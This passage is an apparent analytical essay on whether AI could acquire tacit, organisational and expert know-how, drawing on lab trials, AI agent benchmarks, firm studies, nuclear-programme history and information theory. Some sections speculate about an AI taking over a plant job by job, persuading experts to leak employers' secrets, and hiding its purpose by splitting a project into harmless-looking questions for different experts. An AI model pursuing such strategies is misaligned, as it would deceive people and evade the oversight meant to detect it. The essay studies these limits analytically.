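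Cell culture produced the most surprising result. Biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor, so Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard. Yet 55 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded without a teacher, as did 69 per cent of the group with AI, who succeeded about six days sooner. With eight weeks of attempts and some videos, more than half of the beginners learned a skill reputed to be tacit. The trial doesn't show how long an AI that could do the lab work itself would need, because novices did the work and asked the questions.

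### What happens when the written procedure goes away

Some research is done entirely on a computer and requires no manual skill, so it can show how much models depend on people to spell things out. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 60 research projects in 11 fields. Each project came in several versions with the same data and scoring. One version spelled out the whole procedure, another gave only the method, and a third gave only the goal and the data. The table shows the average scores out of 100, alongside those of the system that did best without guidance.

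| What the system receives | Average of all 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting |
|---|---|---|
| The full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| The method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| The goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |

Knowing how to carry out a method helped a great deal, but knowing only which one to use helped little. Similarly, the laser builders had the circuit diagram but lacked the layout. Zhou and colleagues had experts write out the full procedures, so the missing knowledge was relational by definition. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since a scorer built around a reference solution may give less credit to a sound alternative. More thinking also recovered part of the loss. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's thinking setting by one level increased its score with only the goal and data from 40.86 to 51.60.

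Even a system that can carry out every step may not be able to judge whether the result is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

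The logs suggest why. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But these reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. They could read the field's stated criteria in the conference's review form, but they couldn't tell which objections researchers in the field would treat as decisive. The knowledge they lacked is close to what the gravitational-wave physicists had.

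That makes it the best evidence here for Collins's view of collective knowledge, but it is limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the papers. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, expect AI to spread slowly. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The team members disagree about whether the agents lacked judgement, lacked creativity or just stuck to an early idea. Better training might fix any of these problems without the agent joining a research group.

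### What each kind costs a learner

To acquire relational knowledge, the learner has to find someone who has the missing detail and get them to share it, or rediscover it by trial. Once they meet, passing it on may take only an afternoon. An AI that already knows the physics may need fewer answers, but it has to recognise what it is missing. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) offers one way to study this. An agent works on an ASI-Bench project without the method and can consult a simulated researcher who has it.

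Acquiring somatic knowledge takes practice, which requires a body with suitable senses, materials to spoil and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, every participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and cells took days to grow however well anybody understood them. The delay therefore depends on how many attempts the skill takes, how long each one lasts and how many can go on at once. The fact that people can't put the skill into words doesn't mean that any of these must stay at the human level.

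A learner acquires collective knowledge by taking part in a community, and other people set the pace. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than its colleagues still has to wait for them to read its proposal and argue about it. For many purposes, an AI could do without collective knowledge. If it wanted one working laser, it would not need to know which papers laser physicists don't take seriously. It would need more of this knowledge to run a business that depends on customers, suppliers and inspectors.

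Access to tacit knowledge can also depend on participation, partly because participation builds trust. Trust mattered in the sapphire measurements that Collins studied in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. The physicists in Glasgow had to believe that the Moscow figure was real before it made sense to keep trying for it, and people are readier to explain their tricks to a colleague they know. An AI that needed such details from a specialist would have to earn the same trust, work through someone the specialist already trusted, or find the details by experiment.

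## Know-how that belongs to an organization and to no single member

A laser builder could take his skill to another laboratory, but no single employee could do that with the know-how that runs a refinery or a car factory, because each has only a part of it. Together the employees have a routine, a repeated pattern of action spread over several members of an organisation. Routines are shared, like collective tacit knowledge, but one firm can have a routine that its nearest rival lacks.

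The standard account comes from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued against the textbook view that a firm's knowledge is like a book of blueprints, so that anyone who builds the same plant and hires the same kinds of people gets the same output. They cite Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

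### How a plant can work when nobody understands all of it

According to Nelson and Winter, knowing a job largely means knowing how to respond to signals. A signal can be an order, a glance, a gauge reading or a half-built car arriving at a workstation. A crane operator knows which hand signal means "down a little more", and the person on the ground knows when to give it, but what each of them knows is useless without the other.

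The change of shift at an invented chemical plant shows how this can work with four people.

| Person | What they notice | What they do | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night operator | A pump has started to rattle | Hangs its tag on the lower hook of a board | What happens to the tag after he goes home |
| Day operator | The tag is on the lower hook | Switches to the spare pump | That the first pump rattled |
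| Laboratory technician | The spare pump's light is on | Takes the morning sample twenty minutes late | That the spare pump feeds a longer pipe, which takes time to flush |
| Fitter | A pump is standing idle | Checks its bearings | Who switched it off, or why |

Together these people repair pumps before they break and avoid testing stale liquid, but none of them could tell a visitor that the plant does either of these things. Suppose the technician retires and her successor takes the sample at the time printed in the manual. He tests liquid that has stood in the pipe all night and reports contamination. Nobody at the plant can explain the result, because only the technician knew that she used to wait.

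A list of what each person can do would not have prevented this. If each of the four could respond in ten ways, the list would have 40 entries, but there would be 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, and perhaps only a handful would keep the plant running. These numbers are illustrative, but Nelson and Winter also think a firm's ability to produce depends on getting the right combination, and that the right skills and a written recipe are not enough.

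Organisations preserve this know-how mostly by using it every day; in Nelson and Winter's phrase, they "remember by doing". Manuals and files help, but people also take cues about what to do next from the layout of the equipment, so a fire destroys information as well as buildings. People lose skill at tasks that come up only every year or two, and drills are a poor substitute for doing the actual task. Nelson and Winter mainly had in mind organisations that do much the same thing for long periods, and they say that research laboratories and consulting firms do not fit the account neatly. It therefore applies better to an AI that wants to run a factory than to one that wants to invent something.

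They also describe a routine as a truce. Members of an organisation want different things, and a stable routine includes an unspoken settlement about how hard people work and which rules they may ignore. For example, the official day may start at nine, but little gets done before half past. Everyone allows for this, and a few people who suddenly kept to the rules could disrupt everyone else's work. Because nobody has written down the terms, people may treat even a sensible change as an attempt to renegotiate them.

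### Routines in the laboratory

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan produced small routines experimentally by having pairs of people play a cooperative card game. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) gives the rules. The six cards are the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, two lie face down, one lies face up, and one lies on a spot called the target. The players take turns swapping the card they hold for one on the board, and the pair earns more the faster it gets the red two onto the target. One player may replace the target card only with a card of the same colour, and the other only with a card of the same number.

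If the black four is on the target, neither player can finish alone. The player who has to keep the number can put down the red four, and the partner can then replace it with the red two. Or the partner can put down the black two first, and the other player can then replace it with the red two. Both routes work, but the players have to take the same one without seeing each other's cards.

Cohen and Bacdayan report that pairs of players developed interlocking patterns with the main features of organisational routines. They argue that each player stored their own part in procedural memory, the largely automatic memory behind habits and skills, whose contents are hard to put into words. This could explain why routines persist when they shouldn't. People perform a practised sequence quickly and reliably, but they may also apply it automatically to a situation it doesn't suit.

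Egidi repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who all played the same 40 deals. Players couldn't memorise all the possible sequences, so each learned a few personal rules of the form "if this card is showing, make this move". Each pair's routine emerged from the two players' rules, though neither player knew everything a supervisor would have needed to direct the best play. Egidi could study these rules because a computer had recorded every move. An observer with a full record can therefore learn things about a routine that its participants don't know, at least in a game where players choose from five moves at each turn.

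People can also learn to revise a routine. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks had 168 people play an extended version of the game in pairs, then told them without warning to swap roles. The researchers had given some pairs a greater capacity to change their routines. These pairs used more suitable sequences of moves and coordinated more and more efficiently, but they also deliberated more as they played.

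In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and some alone. A week later everyone worked in threes, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained together stayed in their groups, while those who had trained alone were put into new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

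These groups had also had more time to get to know each other, which might have helped in itself. But Liang and colleagues concluded from videotapes of the sessions that the main cause was transactive memory, which means that members of a group know who remembers what, so nobody has to remember everything. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field studies consistently found that workgroups with better transactive memory performed better.

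Firms often have trouble copying their own practices, even though they can send people to look at the original. Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) analysed 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to transfer a practice between units of the same company, in eight companies. Szulanski found three bigger obstacles than lack of motivation, which managers tend to blame. The receiving unit lacked the background knowledge to use the practice, people did not understand exactly why it worked, and the two units got on badly. The questionnaires record what participants thought had happened, so they may understate causes that nobody noticed. A superhuman learner might overcome the first obstacle quickly. The second is harder, because the learner can't get an explanation by asking people if none of them has one.

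### Why asking everyone is not enough

These findings support an argument that a single learner, however clever, can't take over a routine by questioning the people who carry it out:

1. Each member knows how to respond to the signals they receive, but often not what happens to the signals they send.
2. Members do much of their own part automatically and can't describe it.
3. They may be unwilling to disclose other parts, such as how easy the job is or which shortcuts they take.
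4. Therefore their answers, put together, would leave out some of the parts and many of the connections between them.

A patient interviewer could recover more than this suggests. After hearing about the tag from the night operator, she could ask the day operator what the lower hook means and who else watches the pumps. In the invented plant, she would learn nearly everything this way except the reason for the technician's delay, which an engineer could find by measuring the pipe. Interviews fail when people don't notice what they are responding to or won't talk about it.

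Some know-how does spread through conversation alone. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports a field experiment in which a sales company encouraged employees to discuss their techniques with a randomly chosen colleague in short meetings. Average sales revenue rose substantially during the experiment and afterwards, most of all for people whose partners were high performers. But one salesperson can often adopt another's technique without anyone else changing what they do, whereas the technician's twenty minutes are useful only because of what the day operator does.

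### Watching every member at once

An AI could follow all the members at once through records, cameras and other sensors, without relying on interviews, and see who gives each signal and who responds to it. No manager has enough attention to do this. In the invented plant, an AI could find the technician's delay by comparing the pump log with the sample times, even if nobody had mentioned it.

But this works only if the sensors pick up what people respond to. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Mary Shaw, 2026) describes Shaw's visit to a chemical company that had just brought the data from its whole plant into one control room. The company had less control than it expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems as they walked around, from a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil, and none of this reached the control room. Microphones and chemical detectors might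 capture some of it, but someone has to know where to put them, and the operators may not be able to say.

Records also contain more about what people did than about why. Shaw reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture had largely succeeded in using AI to recover a program's structure from its code, but had largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. An AI could carry out a routine without knowing the reasons for it, as employees do every day, but it would need the reasons when conditions changed and it had to decide what it could safely alter.

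Rare events set another limit. Suppose that some kind of emergency happens at random, on average once a year. The chance of seeing at least one in *t* years of watching is

1 − e^(−*t*)

which for three months is about 22 per cent. An AI that watched 100 similar plants for the same three months would see about 25 such emergencies, but this would help only if the plants dealt with them in similar ways. People who know that an AI is watching might also hide the shortcuts that keep the work going.

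### Taking over the organisation, or building a new one

An AI could also learn a routine by taking part in it. Nelson and Winter explain how a firm can copy a plant that nobody fully understands. For each job that depends on unusual knowledge, the person who does it either trains a newcomer for the new plant or moves there and leaves a trained successor behind. If each job is copied accurately enough, the jobs fit together in the new plant because they did in the old one. An AI could take over a plant in the same way, one job at a time, while the remaining staff corrected its mistakes.

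The staff would have to cooperate, though, and Nelson and Winter warn that some people are unwilling to pass on their knowledge even when their firm is only expanding. Shaw reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to hire back senior engineers. Ford's case shows that a firm can lose knowledge by letting experienced people go too early, but not how well a gradual takeover would work.

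Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines an organisation with no human members to learn from. He assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can, and he gives several reasons why a firm made up of them would escape the usual limits:

- It could copy its best workers, and whole teams that work well together, with their tacit knowledge intact.
- A central AI could absorb what every copy learned and pass it on to the others.
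- The workers would not have interests of their own that conflicted with the firm's, so there would be no need for a truce.
- A successful firm could copy itself, which human firms find very hard.

Patel says he is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Nelson and Winter give his idea some support by pointing out that an imitator only needs a routine about as profitable as its rival's, even if the details differ. A firm of AI copies could do without the tag on the hook, because the night-shift copy could tell the day-shift copy about the rattle.

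The copies would still have to discover that the spare pump feeds a longer pipe, because that is a fact about the plant, not its staff. The Hungarian bulb factory had the right machine and still spent a year without success. So a firm made of copies could avoid many coordination problems between people, but it would still need to run trials on its own equipment. Patel's second point also depends on continual learning, the ability of AIs to keep learning on the job. In a December 2025 post, Patel wrote that AIs might take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level at this.

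### How well groups of AI agents coordinate

Many copies of an AI may eventually be able to run at once. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AIs as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. They calculate that if effective computing power kept growing at its recent rate for another decade, the number of AI instances that could run would grow by a factor larger than the world's population. How much these instances could achieve together would depend on how well they divided the work.

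In tests with 2025 models, whether a group of AI agents outperformed a single agent depended on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compared single agents with four kinds of group across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, groups with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Mistakes also multiplied more when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work. Much plant work resembles the planning task, because what one person does changes what the next has to do.

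Identical agents can get in each other's way. In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described having 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The copies made good progress while they had many separate bugs to fix. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working again by having each copy work on different files. He also gave some copies special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

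Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported a similar problem in January 2026. At first, its agents had equal status and chose tasks from a shared list. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and they avoided difficult work. Results improved when Cursor made some agents planners and others workers. In both cases, agents with identical training did better when they had different roles. But these are companies' accounts of their own projects, not controlled comparisons, and newer models may have less need for assigned roles.

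Another reason Patel expects copies to specialise is limited network capacity. He thinks skills and tacit knowledge take up much more of it than facts do, so it would be wasteful for every copy to have all of them. Specialised copies would no longer be interchangeable. Like the people who assembled radios, they would have to know which of them could do what, though they could keep that information in a shared file instead of learning it by training together.

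## How much know-how moves with recruited experts

An AI that lacks a skill may not have to rediscover it if people who already have it can help. The AI could bring in an expert to do the work or train others on the spot, question the expert remotely, or pay the expert to write down procedures and judge other attempts. The failure of laser builders who had only papers to work from doesn't show how much a paid expert could write down, because nobody had been paid to make those papers complete.

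### What one person can carry

The best measurements of how much know-how moves with a person come from Wall Street. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) and the earlier *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) examine star security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. The earlier article covers 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of professional money managers ranked them among the best in their industry.

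Analysts suit the question because little else changes when they switch banks. They usually cover the same industry for the same clients and don't have to leave New York. Groysberg and colleagues interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85 per cent of them thought that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

Judged by the rankings, 46 per cent of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. How far it fell depended on where they went.

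| Kind of move | Share of analysts who moved | What happened to their performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar capabilities | 57% | It fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | It fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | It did not fall significantly |

Analysts who took colleagues with them showed no significant decline either, in the short or the long term. Their teams included other analysts, salespeople and traders, so part of the old bank's routine moved too. A salesperson passes an analyst's recommendations to clients and reports back what the clients decide. One star who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told the researchers about spending three days trying to get information from a company. An assistant at Merrill would have had it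 in less than an hour. Some new colleagues also resented the newcomer's pay and withheld information.

These figures may overstate how much skill analysts lost by moving. The money managers voted partly on how accessible and responsive an analyst was, so a weaker sales force could lose an analyst votes even if the research was as good as before. Banks may also hire stars at their peak, when some decline is likely anyway. And an average fall of a fifth means that most of what clients valued did move with the analyst. An AI trying to acquire a skill would save a great deal of time if it got four fifths of it on the first day.

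Hiring an expert doesn't guarantee that anyone else will learn from them. In research summarised by IESE Business School, Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro found that the arrival of a star analyst did not, on balance, improve the performance of the analysts already there. They propose that the star draws resources away from lower-status colleagues. Competition for resources might matter less to an AI, but it would still have to arrange for the expert to teach as well as work.

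Machinery is closer to what an AI would have to master in the physical world, and a single recruit has sometimes brought enough know-how to make a machine work. Many of the first people who tried to build cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator, could not do it without a student of Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the machine at Berkeley. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the physicist Merle Tuve brought a Berkeley graduate to Washington to make sure his own cyclotron would work.

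Samuel Slater did something similar for cotton spinning. He entered an English water-powered mill as a boy, and the owner, Jedediah Strutt, taught him how the machines worked. English law forbade him to take this knowledge to the United States, so at 21 he left disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. In Rhode Island, Moses Brown and his family firm had failed in every attempt to start a mill. Slater offered Brown his services in a letter of 2 December 1789, which Housman quotes in *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*.

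Brown hired him that month. Slater decided that Brown's machines would not work, so he and local mechanics built new ones, which were running by December 1790, according to the National Park Service. Slater and his partners opened their mill four years after he arrived, according to a sign at the site reproduced in the Historical Marker Database's *Birthplace of American Manufacturing*. So one recruit turned repeated failure into a first success within a year, and a permanent mill took about three more years.

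Slater knew more of a routine than a stock analyst does. In seven years he had risen from apprentice to overseer of machinery and mill construction, so he had seen how the jobs in a mill fitted together. He also found mechanics in Pawtucket who could make what he described. Today's refineries and chip factories divide the work among far more specialists, so an AI might need to recruit dozens of people to get what Brown got from Slater.

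### Spies, advisers and years of further work

Governments have tried harder to acquire know-how for nuclear weapons than for almost anything else. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the history of these programmes and on designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the original learning.

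The main evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long other countries took to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave the work top priority, and they set out simply to copy the design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also began by copying the American bomb, which several British scientists had worked on, and it also took longer than the Americans had.

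Missing know-how was only part of the reason, because the Soviet Union also had to build a whole industry in a country that the war had devastated. Nobody can say how many of the four years went into relearning what the Americans knew. The copiers might also have taken much longer without the documents. There is no programme with the same resources but no spies that would allow a better comparison.

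Fuchs allows a second comparison, because he later worked for Britain in person, while the Soviet Union had only what he had handed over. Dennis concludes that both countries still had to reinvent the know-how. This is weak evidence that an expert in person is worth no more than his papers, because Fuchs was one physicist from a laboratory that came to need several thousand staff, and he never had most of their combined knowledge. An American law of 1946 also cut Britain off from its former partners, so the British could not ask the people who had the rest of it.

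Even within one country, access to the files was not enough. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. They had deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so the failures are weaker evidence about copying a design than about how far another laboratory's records help with a new one.

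Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. They mostly sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home, where they could teach others. Dennis describes an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have instructed Iranians. For an AI, the equivalent of training abroad would be working inside a firm that already has the skill. It could do this openly, as a product the firm had bought.

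Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might produce something crude reasonably quickly. Their long timelines are therefore better evidence of how long a state needs for reliable production than of the earliest possible success.

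Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a Chinese prototype of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, built by former engineers of the Dutch firm ASML. The prototype had not yet made working chips, but insiders thought it might by 2030. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, October 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

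### Asking many experts at once

A capable AI would interview experts better than most visitors to a laboratory do. Visitors to some of the laser laboratories learned only what they thought to ask about. An AI that knew the physics of inductance might have asked how long the lead was. It could also ask every willing expert the same questions and compare the answers.

Suppose that each expert has a probability *p* of mentioning some necessary detail. If their omissions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* experts mentions it is

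1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an illustrative *p* of 0.3, the AI would have a 30 per cent chance of hearing the detail from one expert and a 97 per cent chance of hearing it from at least one of ten. Comparing accounts would also expose unnecessary requirements. For example, an AI that had spoken to the group with the banister rail would not have spent six months machining electrodes to an exact curve.

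The assumption of independence favors the AI, because experts who trained in the same laboratory tend to overlook the same things. If none of them has noticed a detail, *p* is zero and asking more of them doesn't help. An expert also can't describe over the telephone how much grease feels right on a thread. For that, the AI would need the expert to apply the grease, or a recording from sensors that measure what the expert's hands do.

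### Paying experts for records and judgements

AI developers already buy expertise in written form. Typically, a professional sets a realistic task from their work and supplies either a worked solution or a list of what a good answer must contain. The professional may also mark the model's attempts. The developer then trains the model to imitate the solutions or to earn better marks.

Judging can bring out knowledge that writing misses. A welder who can't say what makes a joint good can often say which of two joints is better. In a common method, a program gives each attempt a score *s*, and the developer adjusts the program until the scores predict the experts' choices. The probability that an expert prefers attempt A to attempt B is modelled as

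P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the expert should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Nobody has to state a rule for this to work, but the method passes on the experts' mistakes along with their skill. Judges who believed that electrodes had to be exactly machined would have marked down the banister rail unless they had seen the laser fire. For physical work, somebody also has to make the joints before anyone can compare them.

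The amount of paid work could be very large. If every failure took one engineer a week to fix, as at Mechanize, a hypothetical staff of 500 engineers working 50 weeks a year would fix 25,000 failures a year. To guess the total, Reed asks how well models would program if the internet had never existed and AI developers had to commission their training material. He guesses that producing this material would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

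Reed's guess of ten billion hours, a year's work for five million people, is for learners like today's. If a superhuman learner needed only a thousandth as much material, 5,000 people could produce it in a year. Reed objects that efficiency can't help a learner with no data, but this objection is much weaker if somebody pays experts to produce the data. The dispute then depends on how much data the learner needs and whether experts can supply it away from their usual colleagues and equipment.

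Reed also thinks that organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and he cites Ukraine as one that is using it. These organisations could charge a high price or decline to sell. He suggests that an AI company might do better to enter an industry, run the business itself, and then move on to the next. The results for star analysts partly support this idea, since a company that bought a working firm would get the expert's team and equipment too, along with the local habits for as long as the staff stayed.

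Experts may also pass on findings by using a model in their work. Suppose a research group discusses years of unpublished results with a model, which then helps to make a discovery. The discovery would depend on years of human work at the usual pace, so we couldn't use it to estimate how long the model would have taken alone. But the model would have received the group's findings without anyone recruiting the group. Scientists who saw a developer take the credit might be less willing to share the next time.

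### What recruitment saves

An expert mostly helps a learner avoid failed attempts. In the earlier illustration, ten laser rebuilds at three weeks each took thirty weeks. An expert who could rule out seven of the ten designs in advance would leave three rebuilds, which would still take three weeks each, or nine weeks in total. If recruiting the expert took four weeks, the project would take thirteen weeks instead of thirty.

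An expert can rule out more wrong approaches when the new workshop closely resembles the old one. Slater knew what a working spinning machine looked like, but he and the mechanics still needed a year to make machines in Rhode Island. The analysts who moved between similar banks needed two years to learn the systems and win over their new colleagues. An AI might learn a new bank's systems much faster, but it would still have to wait for its colleagues to trust it.

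### Experts can refuse, and they can talk

All of this assumes that the experts agree to help. An AI with money could pay many of them, and it might also be unusually good at persuading people. Conversations with AI systems can already shift people's opinions.

People risk little by changing their minds, but an engineer who hands over an employer's secrets risks a career and perhaps a prison sentence. Some people accept such risks, as Slater did, but nobody knows how many would accept them for an AI. Persuasion also doesn't help when experts can't put their knowledge into words, and a reluctant expert can leave out a detail without anyone noticing.

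Some skills have very few experts. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimate that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers in the mid-1990s, and Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. Employers and governments can keep track of a group that small, and any of its members could report being approached. South Africa kept its weapons programme small and secret, but American intelligence could still follow it in reasonable detail.

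Governments trying to stop the spread of know-how can also watch the wrong route. After 1991 the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home because it feared hostile states would hire them. But according to Carrigan, the two governments did little to monitor who was coming to Russia to train, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

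An AI that wanted to hide its purpose could split a project into harmless-looking questions and ask a different expert each one. The experts would then know too little to report the project, but also too little to warn the AI that two parts of it did not fit together, which is often the most useful thing an expert can say. The AI would have to find those faults in its own trials.

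## How few trials a better learner could need

Arithmetic sets a minimum on the number of trials that any learner needs, however clever it is. Suppose that exactly one of *N* possibilities is right, and that each trial can come out in *k* equally likely ways. One trial can sort the possibilities into *k* groups, two trials into *k*² groups, and *n* trials into *k*^*n*. The learner can't be sure of the answer until there are at least as many groups as possibilities, so

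*n* ≥ log *N* / log *k*

An industrial process with 40 on-off switches has 2^40 possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion. If each trial gives only a yes or a no, finding the right setting takes at least 40 trials, because a yes-or-no answer yields at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. A trial with 1,024 equally likely outcomes, such as a fine gauge reading, yields ten bits, so four trials could be enough. At three weeks a trial, as in the illustration of the rebuilt laser, 40 trials in a row would take more than two years and four would take twelve weeks.

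A learner can reach this minimum only if it can design trials that split the remaining possibilities evenly. It can't do this if one setting works and all the others fail in exactly the same way. Each failure then rules out only one setting, and the search takes about 550 billion trials on average. Most real processes are easier to search, because a nearly right setting gives a nearly right result.

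The information in a yes-or-no trial depends on how uncertain the learner is about the outcome. If it gives success a probability *p*, the trial yields on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

A trial that shows only success or failure gives about 0.08 bits on average when success has a 1 per cent chance, so 40 bits would take about 500 trials. A better learner would therefore look for more informative trials as well as think harder about the results. A laser builder who recorded the shape of the current pulse would learn much more from a failure than one who noted only that the laser hadn't fired.

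Unreliable results raise the minimum number of trials. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer one time in five, each trial yields at most 0.28 bits, so the minimum rises from 40 trials to about 144. Prior knowledge lowers the minimum. If known physics leaves only 2^10 possible settings, ten reliable yes-or-no trials could be enough, as could a single trial that yields ten bits.

### The best possible predictor

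A learner often has no list of possibilities to start from. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proved a bound for this harder case, in which a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to give the probability of each new digit. His ideal predictor considers every computer program that could be producing the sequence. It gives a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. As digits arrive, programs that predicted them badly lose influence. The predictor's total expected squared error then obeys

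Σ E[(*M*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) *K*

where Σ adds up the errors over all the predictions, without end, and the other symbols mean the following:

- *μ*ₜ is the true probability that digit number *t* is a 1, given the digits before it.
- *M*ₜ is the probability that the predictor gives.
- E is the average over all the sequences that the true law could produce.
- *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law.
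- ln 2 is about 0.693.

The version of Solomonoff's result in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sums the errors for both digits, which doubles the right-hand side, and includes a small constant that depends on technical choices.

For a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total error is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor could be that far off at most about 1,390 times, even in an endless sequence.

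If the law leaves nothing to chance, Solomonoff's predictor eventually stops making mistakes. If chance plays a part, even somebody who knew the law would sometimes guess wrong. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the predictor makes more mistakes than this person, but the excess grows only with the square root of the number that person makes. The big lasers, for example, worked one day in five. If some of that variation was pure chance, no learner could have predicted all of it.

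Nobody can build the ideal predictor. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, calls Solomonoff's scheme uncomputable. To run it exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs run forever without producing another digit, and no general method can do this. A real AI can only approximate the scheme, and the theorem does not establish how close an approximation would come. The predictor also only observes, whereas an experimenter can choose what to try. Nobody knows *K* for a refinery, where the shortest program would have to include every relevant length of pipe.

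The theorem still shows how much prior knowledge can help. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a more general version, in which the limit depends on the weight *w* that the learner initially gives to the true law. For squared error on one digit, the limit is ½ ln(1/*w*). A starting weight of 2^(−1000) gives a limit of 347, as before. If earlier reading raised the weight to 2^(−100), the limit would fall to about 35. A learner that already knows physics could need far fewer observations of a new machine than an equally good reasoner that starts from nothing.

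### What thinking can and cannot replace

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to change in brightness, and people discover that the changes carry pictures. They have years to study each picture before the next arrives. Yudkowsky thinks a large team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

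The theory makes this less absurd than it sounds. An uncompressed million-pixel picture with 24 bits per pixel holds 24 million bits, and a program for the laws of motion can be very short. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what any real learner would achieve. But it is a good argument that the amount of data people needed to discover a law is a poor guide to how much the discovery requires.

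Most of the 24 million bits, however, have nothing to do with any particular question. The apple falls in the same way whoever owns the orchard, so nobody can learn the owner's name by studying its fall. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this exact. For two possibilities A and B:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data if A) / P(data if B)
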